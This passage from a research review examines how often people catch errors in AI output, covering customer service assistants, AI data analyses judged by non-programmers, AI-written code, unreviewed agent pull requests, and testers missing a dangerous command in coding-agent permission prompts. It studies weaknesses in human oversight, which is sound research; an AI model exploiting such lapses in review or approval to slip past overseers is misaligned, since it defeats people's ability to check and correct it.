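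Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing. Frustration flags tended to come late, while workers who acted unprompted usually took over earlier. The researchers also found that workers made less effort after a frustration flag, sending 8.9 messages on average compared with about 10 after other takeovers. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Lu says workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. But they may send fewer messages because there is less left to say when they take over late.

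The comparison also makes takeovers after frustration flags look worse than they were. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the customer's initial mood, but the customer's mood later worsened in every chat in the frustration group and presumably didn't in many of the matched chats. Annoyed customers tend to give low ratings whoever is helping them, so the worker's intervention can't account for the whole 0.93-point gap.

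One transcript in the paper shows a worker correcting a factual error. A customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. When the customer kept asking about the missing money, a worker took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and arranged to return it. Neither monitoring program compares the AI's statements with the order or the refund rules, so if the customer had accepted the answer, probably only an attentive worker would have caught the error.

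### Satisfied customers with wrong answers

Companies already record ratings, repeat contacts and resolved issues, so these measures are easy to use in a large experiment. Other studies measure things even less related to accuracy. For example, Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, asked agents at a meal delivery company how happy they felt each day. None of these measures shows whether what the agent told the customer was true.

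Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks on day 20 about returning shoes that don't fit. The AI suggests a friendly apology saying the limit is 14 days, and the agent sends it. The customer believes it, thanks the agent and keeps the shoes.

| Measure | Result for this chat | When the error might show up |
|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | Five stars | If the customer already knows the rule |
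| Resolution | Resolved | If the customer disputes the answer |
| Repeat contact | None | If the customer learns the truth within a few days |
| Frustration flag | None | If the customer gets annoyed during the chat |

An agent who correctly refuses a return on day 40 might get one star, so ratings can even favour the wrong answer.

Even a very large experiment can miss such errors. At Alibaba, the estimated effect of the assistant on repeat contacts was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the assistant had added 20 wrong policy statements per 1,000 chats, and 3 of the 20 customers who received them had found out and come back within three days, repeat contacts would have risen by only 0.3 points, which the experiment could not have distinguished from no effect.

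To find these errors, a company would have to select chats at random, including those with five-star ratings and no complaints. A reviewer would then compare each statement with the customer's order and the policy in force that day. To estimate how often agents catch errors, the reviewer would also need each suggestion as the agent saw it and the message the agent sent.

If 2% of suggestions are wrong, a reviewer has to read about 5,000 to find 100 wrong ones. Wang and colleagues used a language model to score thousands of chats, but it rated qualities such as empathy and whether a solution was specific and feasible. A reply such as "You have 14 days to return them" is specific and feasible even when it is wrong because the limit is 30 days.

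The company could plant errors in practice chats, like the wrong suggestions that halved the benefits caseworkers' accuracy. This test would need far fewer cases and would not mislead real customers. Agents might check more carefully in practice than at work, so the company would need to recreate the usual pressure, with several chats open at once and only seconds for each decision.

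## Non-programmers judging AI data analysis

Office staff who can't write code can ask a chatbot to analyse their data. The chatbot writes a program, runs it and describes the result in ordinary language. Because these users can't read the program, they have to judge the analysis from the description. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well marketing and sales staff do this. Of 26 such professionals, 18 said they used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data every day or every week. Virk and Liu asked people directly what was wrong with each answer, whereas the customer service experiments recorded ratings and repeat contacts.

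### Eight questions about television sales

In the first survey, 10 people read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. All had a degree and used marketing data for decisions at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran the code, then explained its methods and results. The researchers edited the explanations where necessary to match the code and clarify jargon, so participants only had to judge whether the approach made sense, not check for hidden bugs.

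Virk and Liu sorted the flaws by whether a reader would need technical knowledge of data science, domain knowledge of marketing, or neither to spot them. Some flaws fit more than one type. They called a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead directly to a bad decision.

| Task | Example of a flaw in the answer | What could reveal it | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add new variables that help predict sales | Left out the delayed effect of marketing | Technical or domain knowledge | No |
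| 2. Choose the model that best predicts sales | Judged models by a figure that is hard to interpret | Technical knowledge or careful reading | Yes |
| 3. Find the settings, within reasonable ranges, that maximise sales | Adjusted competitors' online advertising, which the company can't control | Domain knowledge | Yes |
| 4. Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tested only $1,000 | Technical knowledge or careful reading | Yes |
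| 5. Explain why weeks with similar marketing had different sales | Said outside factors mattered but didn't discuss any, such as holidays | Technical or domain knowledge | No |
| 6. Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compared sales only with the same week's marketing | Technical knowledge | Yes |
| 7. Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays | Domain knowledge | No |
| 8. Estimate how promotions or discounts affect sales | Assumed that extra marketing never brings diminishing returns | Technical or domain knowledge | Yes |

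The survey encouraged participants to be sceptical. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

### What the ten participants found

Participants did not find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and everyone missed some of the safety-critical ones.

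In task 3, for example, the AI considered only values within the company's past range. All 10 participants missed the problem, although Virk and Liu point out that it takes no technical skill to see that a company can spend more on advertising than it ever has. A careful analyst might have set the same limit, though, because the task asked for "reasonable ranges" and a model's predictions are less reliable outside the data it learnt from.

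Of the flaws people named, 72% involved technical content, 33% involved marketing, and 41% needed neither kind of knowledge (the types overlap). People without technical training can evidently make valid technical criticisms. But these percentages are shares of the flaws people found, so they don't measure how often people catch each type of flaw. Six of the eight examples in the table involve technical content anyway.

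Marketing knowledge didn't reliably help either. Most participants failed to notice that the AI had ignored holidays when explaining sales peaks. Virk and Liu don't class this flaw as safety-critical, but it could be expensive. If sales peaked in a Christmas week that also had a large advertising campaign, a manager who overlooked the holiday might credit the campaign and pay to repeat it in February.

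Many comments were too general to expose a flaw. On task 2, a marketing associate approved of "pitting two models against each other" without asking how well the winner performed. The explanation gave the winner's mean squared error, the average of the squared prediction errors, as about 133,936,095. The square root, about 11,600, is roughly the typical error in the units used for sales. That would be small for weekly sales of a million but large for sales of 20,000, and the explanation didn't give the usual level of sales. A chief marketing officer did object to the lack of supporting data, writing that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

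Some criticisms were mistaken. For example, a real estate manager wanted more data for testing than for training, but analysts normally do the reverse so that the model has enough to learn from. The survey can't show how often people would criticize a flawless analysis, because every analysis contained at least one flaw.

### One price instead of a range

Task 4 was to estimate how much sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. A program should predict sales at several prices across the range and pick the best. The AI's program predicted sales only at $1,000, the middle of the range. Participants saw the result and a description of the method, but not the code. The description matched the code, so they could have noticed that the program tried only one price, and 5 of the 10 did.

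Suppose the company sells 10,000 televisions in an average week, and the model would have made these predictions:

| Price | Predicted weekly sales | Change from average | Weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 11,900 | +19% | $9.52 million |
| $900 | 11,400 | +14% | $10.26 million |
| $1,000 | 10,600 | +6% | $10.60 million |
| $1,100 | 9,900 | −1% | $10.89 million |
| $1,200 | 9,100 | −9% | $10.92 million |

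The AI would report a gain of 6%, which is correct for a price of $1,000, so redoing the calculation would confirm it. But the model predicts a 19% gain at $800, a price the AI never tried. A reader who knows no statistics could ask, "Which prices did you test, and what did the model predict at each?" A reply that listed only one price would reveal the flaw.

In the full table, the lowest price sells the most televisions but the highest brings in the most money, so the manager would also have to decide whether "sales" meant units sold or revenue. The table wouldn't show whether the model's predictions were any good, so the reader would have to go back to task 2 to check that.

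### Numbered steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that people missed the AI's decisions because long paragraphs hid them, or because people couldn't think of another way to do the analysis. They recruited 18 more participants for a second survey with new answers. Each person read four answers laid out in numbered steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each of the AI's decisions. Nine people saw each task in each format.

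| Format | People who noticed that the AI had tested one price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Numbered steps | 8 of 9 |
| Numbered steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

This was the only flaw that numbered steps made much easier to spot. Even for this flaw, a gap at least as wide as the one between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 would occur about 14% of the time if the layout made no difference. The AI's answers had also changed between the surveys, so layout wasn't the only difference. Among everyone who saw numbered steps, with or without alternatives, 12 of 18 noticed the flaw.

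The alternatives often had little effect, even when they pointed directly to a flaw. Task 2 included an error figure that was hard to interpret, and one alternative to it was a score from 0% to 100% for how much of the variation in sales the model explained. Yet participants found more flaws in task 2 without the alternatives, as they did in tasks 4 and 8. Two people said the alternatives were too technical or too focused on method.

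On tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, participants found the most flaws when they saw alternatives, though not the flaws that the alternatives addressed. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in general, but describe this as early evidence. With nine people per format and mixed results, chance could explain much of the pattern. Neither professional experience nor time spent explained why only some participants recognised a better alternative when they saw one.

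Llama 3.1 70B is also well behind current models, which may make fewer of these mistakes, so the surveys don't show how often a marketer would encounter such a flaw today.

### Noticing what isn't there

Participants in the first survey pointed out errors in what the AI wrote more often than omissions. In task 1, for example, nobody named a variable the AI should have added. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes the same difficulty with answers on a Google results page that left out critical context, which readers could find only by opening the original source.

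Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in language models that check AI-written medical notes. The models scored a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the setup. When the error was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues think a checker asked "Is anything missing?" has no specific text to point to. The models did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, though they still missed most omissions.

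People may not always share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed notes containing seeded errors and caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the stated errors. Doctors may have a clearer idea of what belongs in a medical note than marketers have of what belongs in a statistical analysis. But *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

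Staff could borrow the listing method. Before reading an explanation of sales peaks, a marketer could list the likely causes, such as holidays, promotions, price cuts and a competitor running out of stock, then look for each in the answer. The marketer would then notice that the answer left out holidays. Virk and Liu didn't test this, and a list can reveal an omission only if its writer thought of the missing cause.

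### Analysts who could open the data

Virk and Liu's participants had only a written explanation to judge. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, also gave people the code, the original data and the tables from intermediate steps. Their 22 participants checked answers from a 2023 version of OpenAI's Code Interpreter. All worked at a large software company and had experience with data analysis, and half mainly used spreadsheets.

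In 41 of 52 checks, participants began by following what the AI had done. They often turned to the data after noticing a possible problem. One analyst looked through the data table and discovered that the AI had overlooked a separate brand called Nivea Men when asked for the five top-rated Nivea products. Common knowledge also helped, as when another analyst saw *Jurassic World* in an answer about Bollywood films and knew it didn't belong there.

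Quick checks can also make a wrong answer look right. A finance manager said that percentages adding up to 100 would be reassuring. In that task they did add up to 100, but the AI had calculated them the wrong way round.

Another participant checked how many different products customers had bought in November and later returned. The AI had counted units, so two returned copies of the same product counted twice. The participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted the result because it matched. The explanation and code contained the same mistake as the result, so comparing them did not reveal it.

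Participants often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions, such as what it took a column headed "2021" to mean. The tasks differed in other ways, so the stated assumptions may not have been the cause. Gu and colleagues don't give an overall detection rate, so their results can't show how much more access to the data helped participants find errors than a written explanation alone.

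People miss many errors even with full access to a spreadsheet. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) describes experiments in which people working alone found 50% to 60% of the seeded errors, even though they looked at every formula. In practice, people may not look at everything. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, tracked 13 professionals and 34 students and found that those who inspected more cells corrected more errors. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) argues that AI makes inspection harder because users can fill a spreadsheet with formulas they never understood.

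### Working with agents

Newer tools can build a whole workbook from one request. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft tested an Excel agent that asks questions and proposes a plan before it starts. The 24 spreadsheet users answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 users changed its first plan. The plans may have needed little change because the agent had already asked what people wanted. The finished workbooks were similar with and without planning. The study doesn't measure how well people detect errors, because tasks such as making a personal budget had no single right answer.

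*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an agent that pauses after each important step and shows the formula it used. In an early trial, all eight users wanted a "second pair of eyes" because they were often unsure what to question. In the main study, 16 people, mostly graduate students, averaged 2.12 detected issues per session with the pauses and 1.75 without, but these counts include issues the tool itself flagged. They completed about half of the subtasks either way. One participant trusted the step-by-step agent more and felt less need to check thoroughly.

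In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to direct agents that build models to predict things like delivery times. The agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.6, rarely crashed but often produced results that looked complete and contained silent errors. Participants who saw only the raw record of the agent's work succeeded on 5 of 10 tasks, while those who used either of two systems that summarised the work and displayed warnings succeeded on 18 of 20.

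Only people with little technical background benefited from the summaries and warnings. They succeeded on 1 of 6 tasks with the raw record and 10 of 12 with summaries and warnings, while the technical experts succeeded every time. However, all seven failures lasted the full 30 minutes allowed, so some people may have run out of time rather than approved a wrong result. Participants most often acted on warnings with an obvious fix, and mostly did not act on those that required judgement about what the data meant.

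### Success in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is more encouraging about people outside software. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached "verified success" 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. A model read each transcript to infer the user's occupation and judge whether the session had succeeded. Verified success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

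The report measures apparent success, not whether users catch errors. If a marketer received the flawed $1,000 analysis and replied, "Great, that's what I needed", the reply would count as evidence of success, while a complaint about the flaw would count as evidence of failure. The comparison also doesn't isolate people without coding experience, since people in other jobs may know how to code.

Knowledge of the task made a larger difference than occupation. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate or more expert users. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying the rules for a reconciliation and catching a case the program mishandled. But the model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and how often they corrected it, so Anthropic can't separate the effect of knowing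 the subject from the effect of checking the work.

Virk and Liu's participants overlooked the holidays even though they knew marketing. But they were judging finished answers to someone else's questions, while Claude Code users had chosen their own tasks and could ask follow-up questions.

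## Programmers reviewing AI-written code

Programmers can read the code an AI writes, whereas the marketing and sales staff in Virk and Liu's surveys could judge only a description of the AI's work. Programmers have long checked each other's work through code review, in which one or more people read a proposed change to a program, usually before it becomes part of the project's shared code.

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a review starts with a pull request, a proposal to change a project. The request shows deleted lines in red and new ones in green, along with the author's explanation and the results of any automatic tests. Reviewers can comment, ask for changes or approve. Someone in charge of the project then merges the change into the shared code or closes the request. Coding agents can now do the author's part, from writing the code to opening the pull request.

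### Running the code

Reviewers can run code to check it, which they can't do with a legal memo. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose an agent writes a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are less than 0.5 apart. A test could run it on 1, 5 and 5.2, for which the right answer is "yes". If the function returns "no", the reviewer knows something is wrong without understanding the code. A computer can repeat thousands of such tests after every change.

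A passed test covers only the input someone tried. If the function ignores pairs of identical numbers, it will pass the test above but give the wrong answer for 1, 5 and 5. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes this mistake in an AI-written check for a similar function.

Code can also pass every test even when the agent has misunderstood the request. A manager might ask for a list of customers who haven't ordered "this year", meaning since January, and the agent might take it to mean the last 12 months. If the agent writes the tests too, they will contain the same misreading as the code.

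Security flaws are even harder to find by running a program normally. Suppose a shop's website lets customers download their invoices, and every customer in the tests gets the right one. The tests would still pass if customers could open other people's invoices by changing a number in the web address, so the tester has to think of trying that to find the flaw.

Security flaws are common in AI-written code that works. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes the BaxBench benchmark, in which attacks succeeded on about half of the AI-written web applications that worked correctly. In another benchmark, SusVibes, most of the working solutions from coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, found vulnerabilities, most of them critical or high in severity, in code from all seven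 models they tested.

### How many agent-written changes people review

Reviewers can catch errors only in the changes they look at. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects, those with at least 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark). They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them, or 61%. The other 12,975 divide as follows:

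| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Share of those reviewed | Share of all 33,596 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI agents | 7,625 | 58.8% | 22.7% |
| Agents and people | 4,034 | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 10.1% | 3.9% |

The paper's text gives the share reviewed by both agents and people as 40.34%, which doesn't match the count. People left a recorded review on 5,350 requests, or 16% of the total. People may have checked more, because someone can read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues count such a request as unreviewed. But a recorded review may involve little checking, since it can consist of "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and 28% of people's comments were instructions to an agent.

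Agarwal, Miller and colleagues report more reassuring figures in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (July 2026). They collected the pull requests of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026 the figure was about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%.

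Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the choice of projects. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with pull requests from both agents and people. When Duma and colleagues limited their data in a similar way, the share of agent requests with no recorded review fell from 61% to 29%, compared with 35% for human requests. In the remaining projects, 74% of agent requests had no recorded review. In the mixed projects, people left a recorded review on about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written the change.

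Duma and colleagues could not have seen the later fall, because they used a dataset introduced in 2025 and calculated one figure for all of it. They also counted requests that nobody merged, while Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged ones. The two results are therefore compatible. People left many early agent requests without a recorded review, especially in some projects, and later reviewed more of the requests they merged.

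### Who counts as a second pair of eyes

The person who reviews an agent's change is often the one who asked for it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the share of each project's merged changes that had each kind of review, then averaged those shares across projects. The averages cover the whole period and weight small and large projects equally, so the share with no human review is higher than the 12% for February.

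| People in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer. On this reading, about 65% of agent-written changes had an independent check, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the figure for agent-written changes drops to 25%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The person who made a request is well placed to notice that the agent misunderstood it, because they know what they meant. But they may also miss the same problems as the agent, for example if they forgot to mention a rule that a colleague would have remembered.

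Among projects that merged some changes without review, people were most likely to skip reviewing changes to tests. They left 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people were deciding what to review based on risk. A faulty test can't crash the product, but it can make later mistakes harder to notice, so leaving tests unreviewed may be riskier than it seems.

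Agents' changes also merged faster than human-written ones. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026, while the median for human-written changes rose from about five hours to eight. Some of the early merges can't have included a long review, but the later times don't measure how much of the wait anyone spent reading.

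### What reviewers want before they approve

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 reviewers from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Most were experienced with both, and 78% had reviewed at least 10 AI-written requests.

| Reviewers' usual practice | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
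| Approve once they can reason through all the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve such a change but record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

For complicated logic, 65% of reviewers said they run or inspect tests on AI-written changes, compared with 52% on human-written ones. They also gave higher priority to running the code on their own computers, and 21% sometimes rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it, compared with 11% for human-written code. But fewer accepted passing tests as a sufficient reason to approve AI-written changes. Some explained that AI-written tests can be superficial, so reviewers first have to find out what the tests cover.

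Reviewers who found AI-written changes harder to approve most often said this was because they had to check whether the code fitted the rest of the project, including its unwritten rules. Others mentioned code that looks right but isn't, or the lack of an author who could explain it. The share who would pause a review because it was unclear who was responsible for the change rose from 15% to 29%.

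*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, reports that reviewers wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would maintain the code after the merge. They didn't reject changes simply because AI had written them.

These answers are self-reported, and people who answer a survey about code review may be more careful than average. For AI-written code, most of them favour working through the critical cases in their heads, but Kaufman and Murali tested this approach and found it not very reliable.

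### How many errors programmers find

Kaufman and Murali asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a result doesn't meet a stated condition. Developers can use assertions to check AI-written code without reading all of it, but only if the assertions are right.

In an online questionnaire, each participant read up to 10 short functions, along with a description and an AI-written assertion for each. The functions were correct, but about half of the assertions were wrong. The errors were genuine mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models from 2023 or earlier. About two-thirds of the participants were professional developers.

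Participants caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. At those rates, a programmer who checks 1,000 assertions, 100 of them wrong, will catch 49 of the wrong ones and reject about 235 correct ones. Of the 716 that the programmer accepts, 51 will be wrong, so the check lowers the error rate only from 10% to 7%. More than four in five of the assertions the programmer rejects will be correct.

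Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so their ratings did not show which judgements needed another look. They spent 123 seconds on average when they caught an error and 97 when they missed one. Adding a written explanation of the assertion did not make them more accurate overall.

Detection varied widely from one function to another. Kaufman and Murali published results for five functions, chosen because the gap between judgements of the right and wrong assertions was especially large or small:

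| What the function does | Spotted the wrong assertion | Rejected the right assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the items that two lists share | 10% | 8% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are close together | 18% | 23% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 60% | 39% |
| Applies a rule to three numbers if all are whole numbers | 75% | 18% |
| Checks whether brackets match | 82% | 82% |

Each percentage comes from only a dozen or so people, but the two columns together are informative. For the brackets function, 82% of participants rejected the wrong assertion, but they rejected the right one just as often, so they apparently distrusted anything they read about that function. Participants did best on the function with three numbers, where 75% caught the error and 82% accepted the correct version.

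The wrong assertion for that function left out the requirement that all three numbers be whole. Readers could find the omission by comparing the assertion with the description one condition at a time. This is much like the listing method that helped models find omissions in medical notes, except that the programmers already had a list.

Readers had no such help with the wrong assertion about shared items. The function should list each shared item once, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it should return [1]. The assertion referred to the right lists and sorted the result, but it expected [1, 1]. To notice the error, a reader had to think of a list with a repeated number. Running the assertion on such a list would have exposed it immediately.

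Kaufman and Murali then listened to 10 more programmers think aloud through 50 judgements, 11 of which were wrong. Seven of those 11 involved intuition, such as a feeling that the assertion sounded correct. Programmers who already suspected an error often worked through an example on which the assertion would fail, mostly to confirm their suspicion. A reviewer could instead try an empty list, a repeated value and a negative number on every function before forming an opinion.

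### Does experience help?

In this experiment, neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who judged the assertions correctly. Experience with assertions or language models made no clear difference either. The participants' average age was 27, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with decades of practice.

More experienced programmers report reading AI-written code more carefully. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, found a modest correlation of 0.27 between years of experience and careful reading. Only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running the code. All but one had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though someone who uses these tools daily for a year could easily do that once.

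Experience may also help more at work than in a questionnaire. The functions in the experiment were short and self-contained, so participants didn't need to know a company's older code or its unwritten rules. The reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' study most often found these hard to check, and long-serving staff are more likely to know them.

### Beginners with a failing test

Beginners can do well when a failed test shows them that something is wrong. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from the second half of 2025 in which 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to write short programs. When the model produced working code, the researchers' software usually replaced it with a version containing a small, deliberate error. The students saw which tests failed and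 could edit the code or write a new request.

The seeded errors were the sort that programmers make themselves. For example, one program counted each negative number twice, and another started a loop one position too late. Other failures arose naturally, often because the student's request was unclear or incomplete.

| First faulty program in a session | Seeded error | Natural error |
|---|---|---|
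| Students who edited the code first | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Success among those who edited first | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Success after any first response | 89.9% | 51.2% |
| Median size of the edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

Success after an edit means the student got the code to pass without asking the AI again, sometimes after several attempts. The students were not necessarily worse at finding natural errors, because those often required more than a small correction. For example, if a student asked the AI to reverse a list when the task was to sort it, changing a plus to a minus would not fix the program. Pădurean and colleagues also note that seeded errors appeared only after a student had written a request good enough to produce working code, so the two groups were not equivalent.

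These percentages are not detection rates, because the tests had already detected the error and the course had warned students that the AI would probably make mistakes. Comparing the 90% with the 49% in Kaufman and Murali's experiment therefore doesn't show that beginners are better than professionals. A failing test gave the beginners certainty that an error existed and an example of what it did, and the professionals had neither. In ordinary work, someone has to write that test first.

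### Complex code and security fixes

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision labelled as coming from a person or from AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, greater complexity in the surrounding code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions, but the label had no clear effect.

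A label did seem to matter for some people in an experiment on security fixes. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities. For each, participants chose between two patches (small code repairs) that both passed the tests. They preferred patches that made it clear how they removed the vulnerability, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install.

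The researchers then falsely told participants that a person had written one patch and AI the other. GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. Most participants ignored the information, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted that the label was the reason. The false label could not have helped them choose the safer patch. The experiment measured which patch participants preferred, so it doesn't show how often they detect security flaws.

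In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, 47 people wrote security-related code with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistants of the time were much weaker than today's, but Kaufman and Murali found the same misplaced confidence among programmers three years later. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined code that recent tools had produced for people who weren't programmers. Every automation script in the study contained vulnerabilities, and a non-expert reading the code would have had no reason to suspect them.

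## How checking changes with time and repeated use

Most of the experiments so far tested people only once. Staff who use the same tool every day may check its output differently after an hour, a month or a year.

Staff can check less by examining fewer outputs or by examining each one less closely. Neither is necessarily a mistake, because a person who has found a tool reliable has less reason to check it. To tell sensible trust from neglect, researchers need to know how many errors got through, and few have measured that over time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

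### Within a session

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), He, Kim and colleagues gave 13 staff at a US research lab eight questions, each with a plan that split the work among several AI agents. For example, to find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, one agent might look up the counts and another calculate the average. The plans could contain errors, which participants had to correct before producing an answer. Each person's visit lasted 70 to 171 minutes. The software ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two 2024 models.

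Early on, participants often recalculated figures and inspected the agents' intermediate results. In the second half, they checked less and sometimes accepted answers that merely looked plausible. He et al. attribute the decline to fatigue and a rush to finish. They observed it but didn't count checks, so its size is unknown.

They also report that trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale while checking fell. But the first rating, taken before the tasks, was about whether information from language models is accurate, while the second was about whether two editing functions in the software made appropriate changes. Participants may have trusted those functions more than chatbots in general from the start.

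Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports detection rates. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

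Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, which would exaggerate the decline. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people do badly. But five in six testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts, so long sessions can't explain most of the misses.

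Psychologists have studied this kind of task in people for decades, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on language models, summarises two of their findings. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people who are still watching for a rare signal detect fewer as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. The other is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less as it becomes more reliable.

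People may also catch fewer errors because they have become less willing to object. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how suspicious they must be before they reject one. If a reviewer goes from catching 6 errors in 10 to catching 3, and their false alarms fall from 9 to 2, they may be able to spot errors as well as before but reject fewer outputs. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands early and late, so we can't tell from its figures whether testers became worse at spotting unsafe commands or less willing to refuse them.

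Vigilance research applies only partly to office work, because someone watching a screen for a brief signal has one chance to notice it, while a worker reviewing a report can usually pause, open a source and come back.

People don't always check less as a session goes on. The benefits caseworkers, for example, accepted suggestions at a steady rate throughout their test. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos over three rounds, and more of them went straight to the AI assistant in later rounds instead of watching the relevant part of the video. But when the researchers switched from a helpful assistant to a deceptive one, the share who asked the AI and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. A minority evidently noticed something was wrong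 and responded by checking.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users, some of whom described the same response. One said that after seeing the AI do a good job, "I become mindless". Another recalled that a made-up article "snapped me out of it".

To see whether such an effect lasts, the researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent to write six functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that made it fail the supplied tests, and one had a silent defect but still passed them. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

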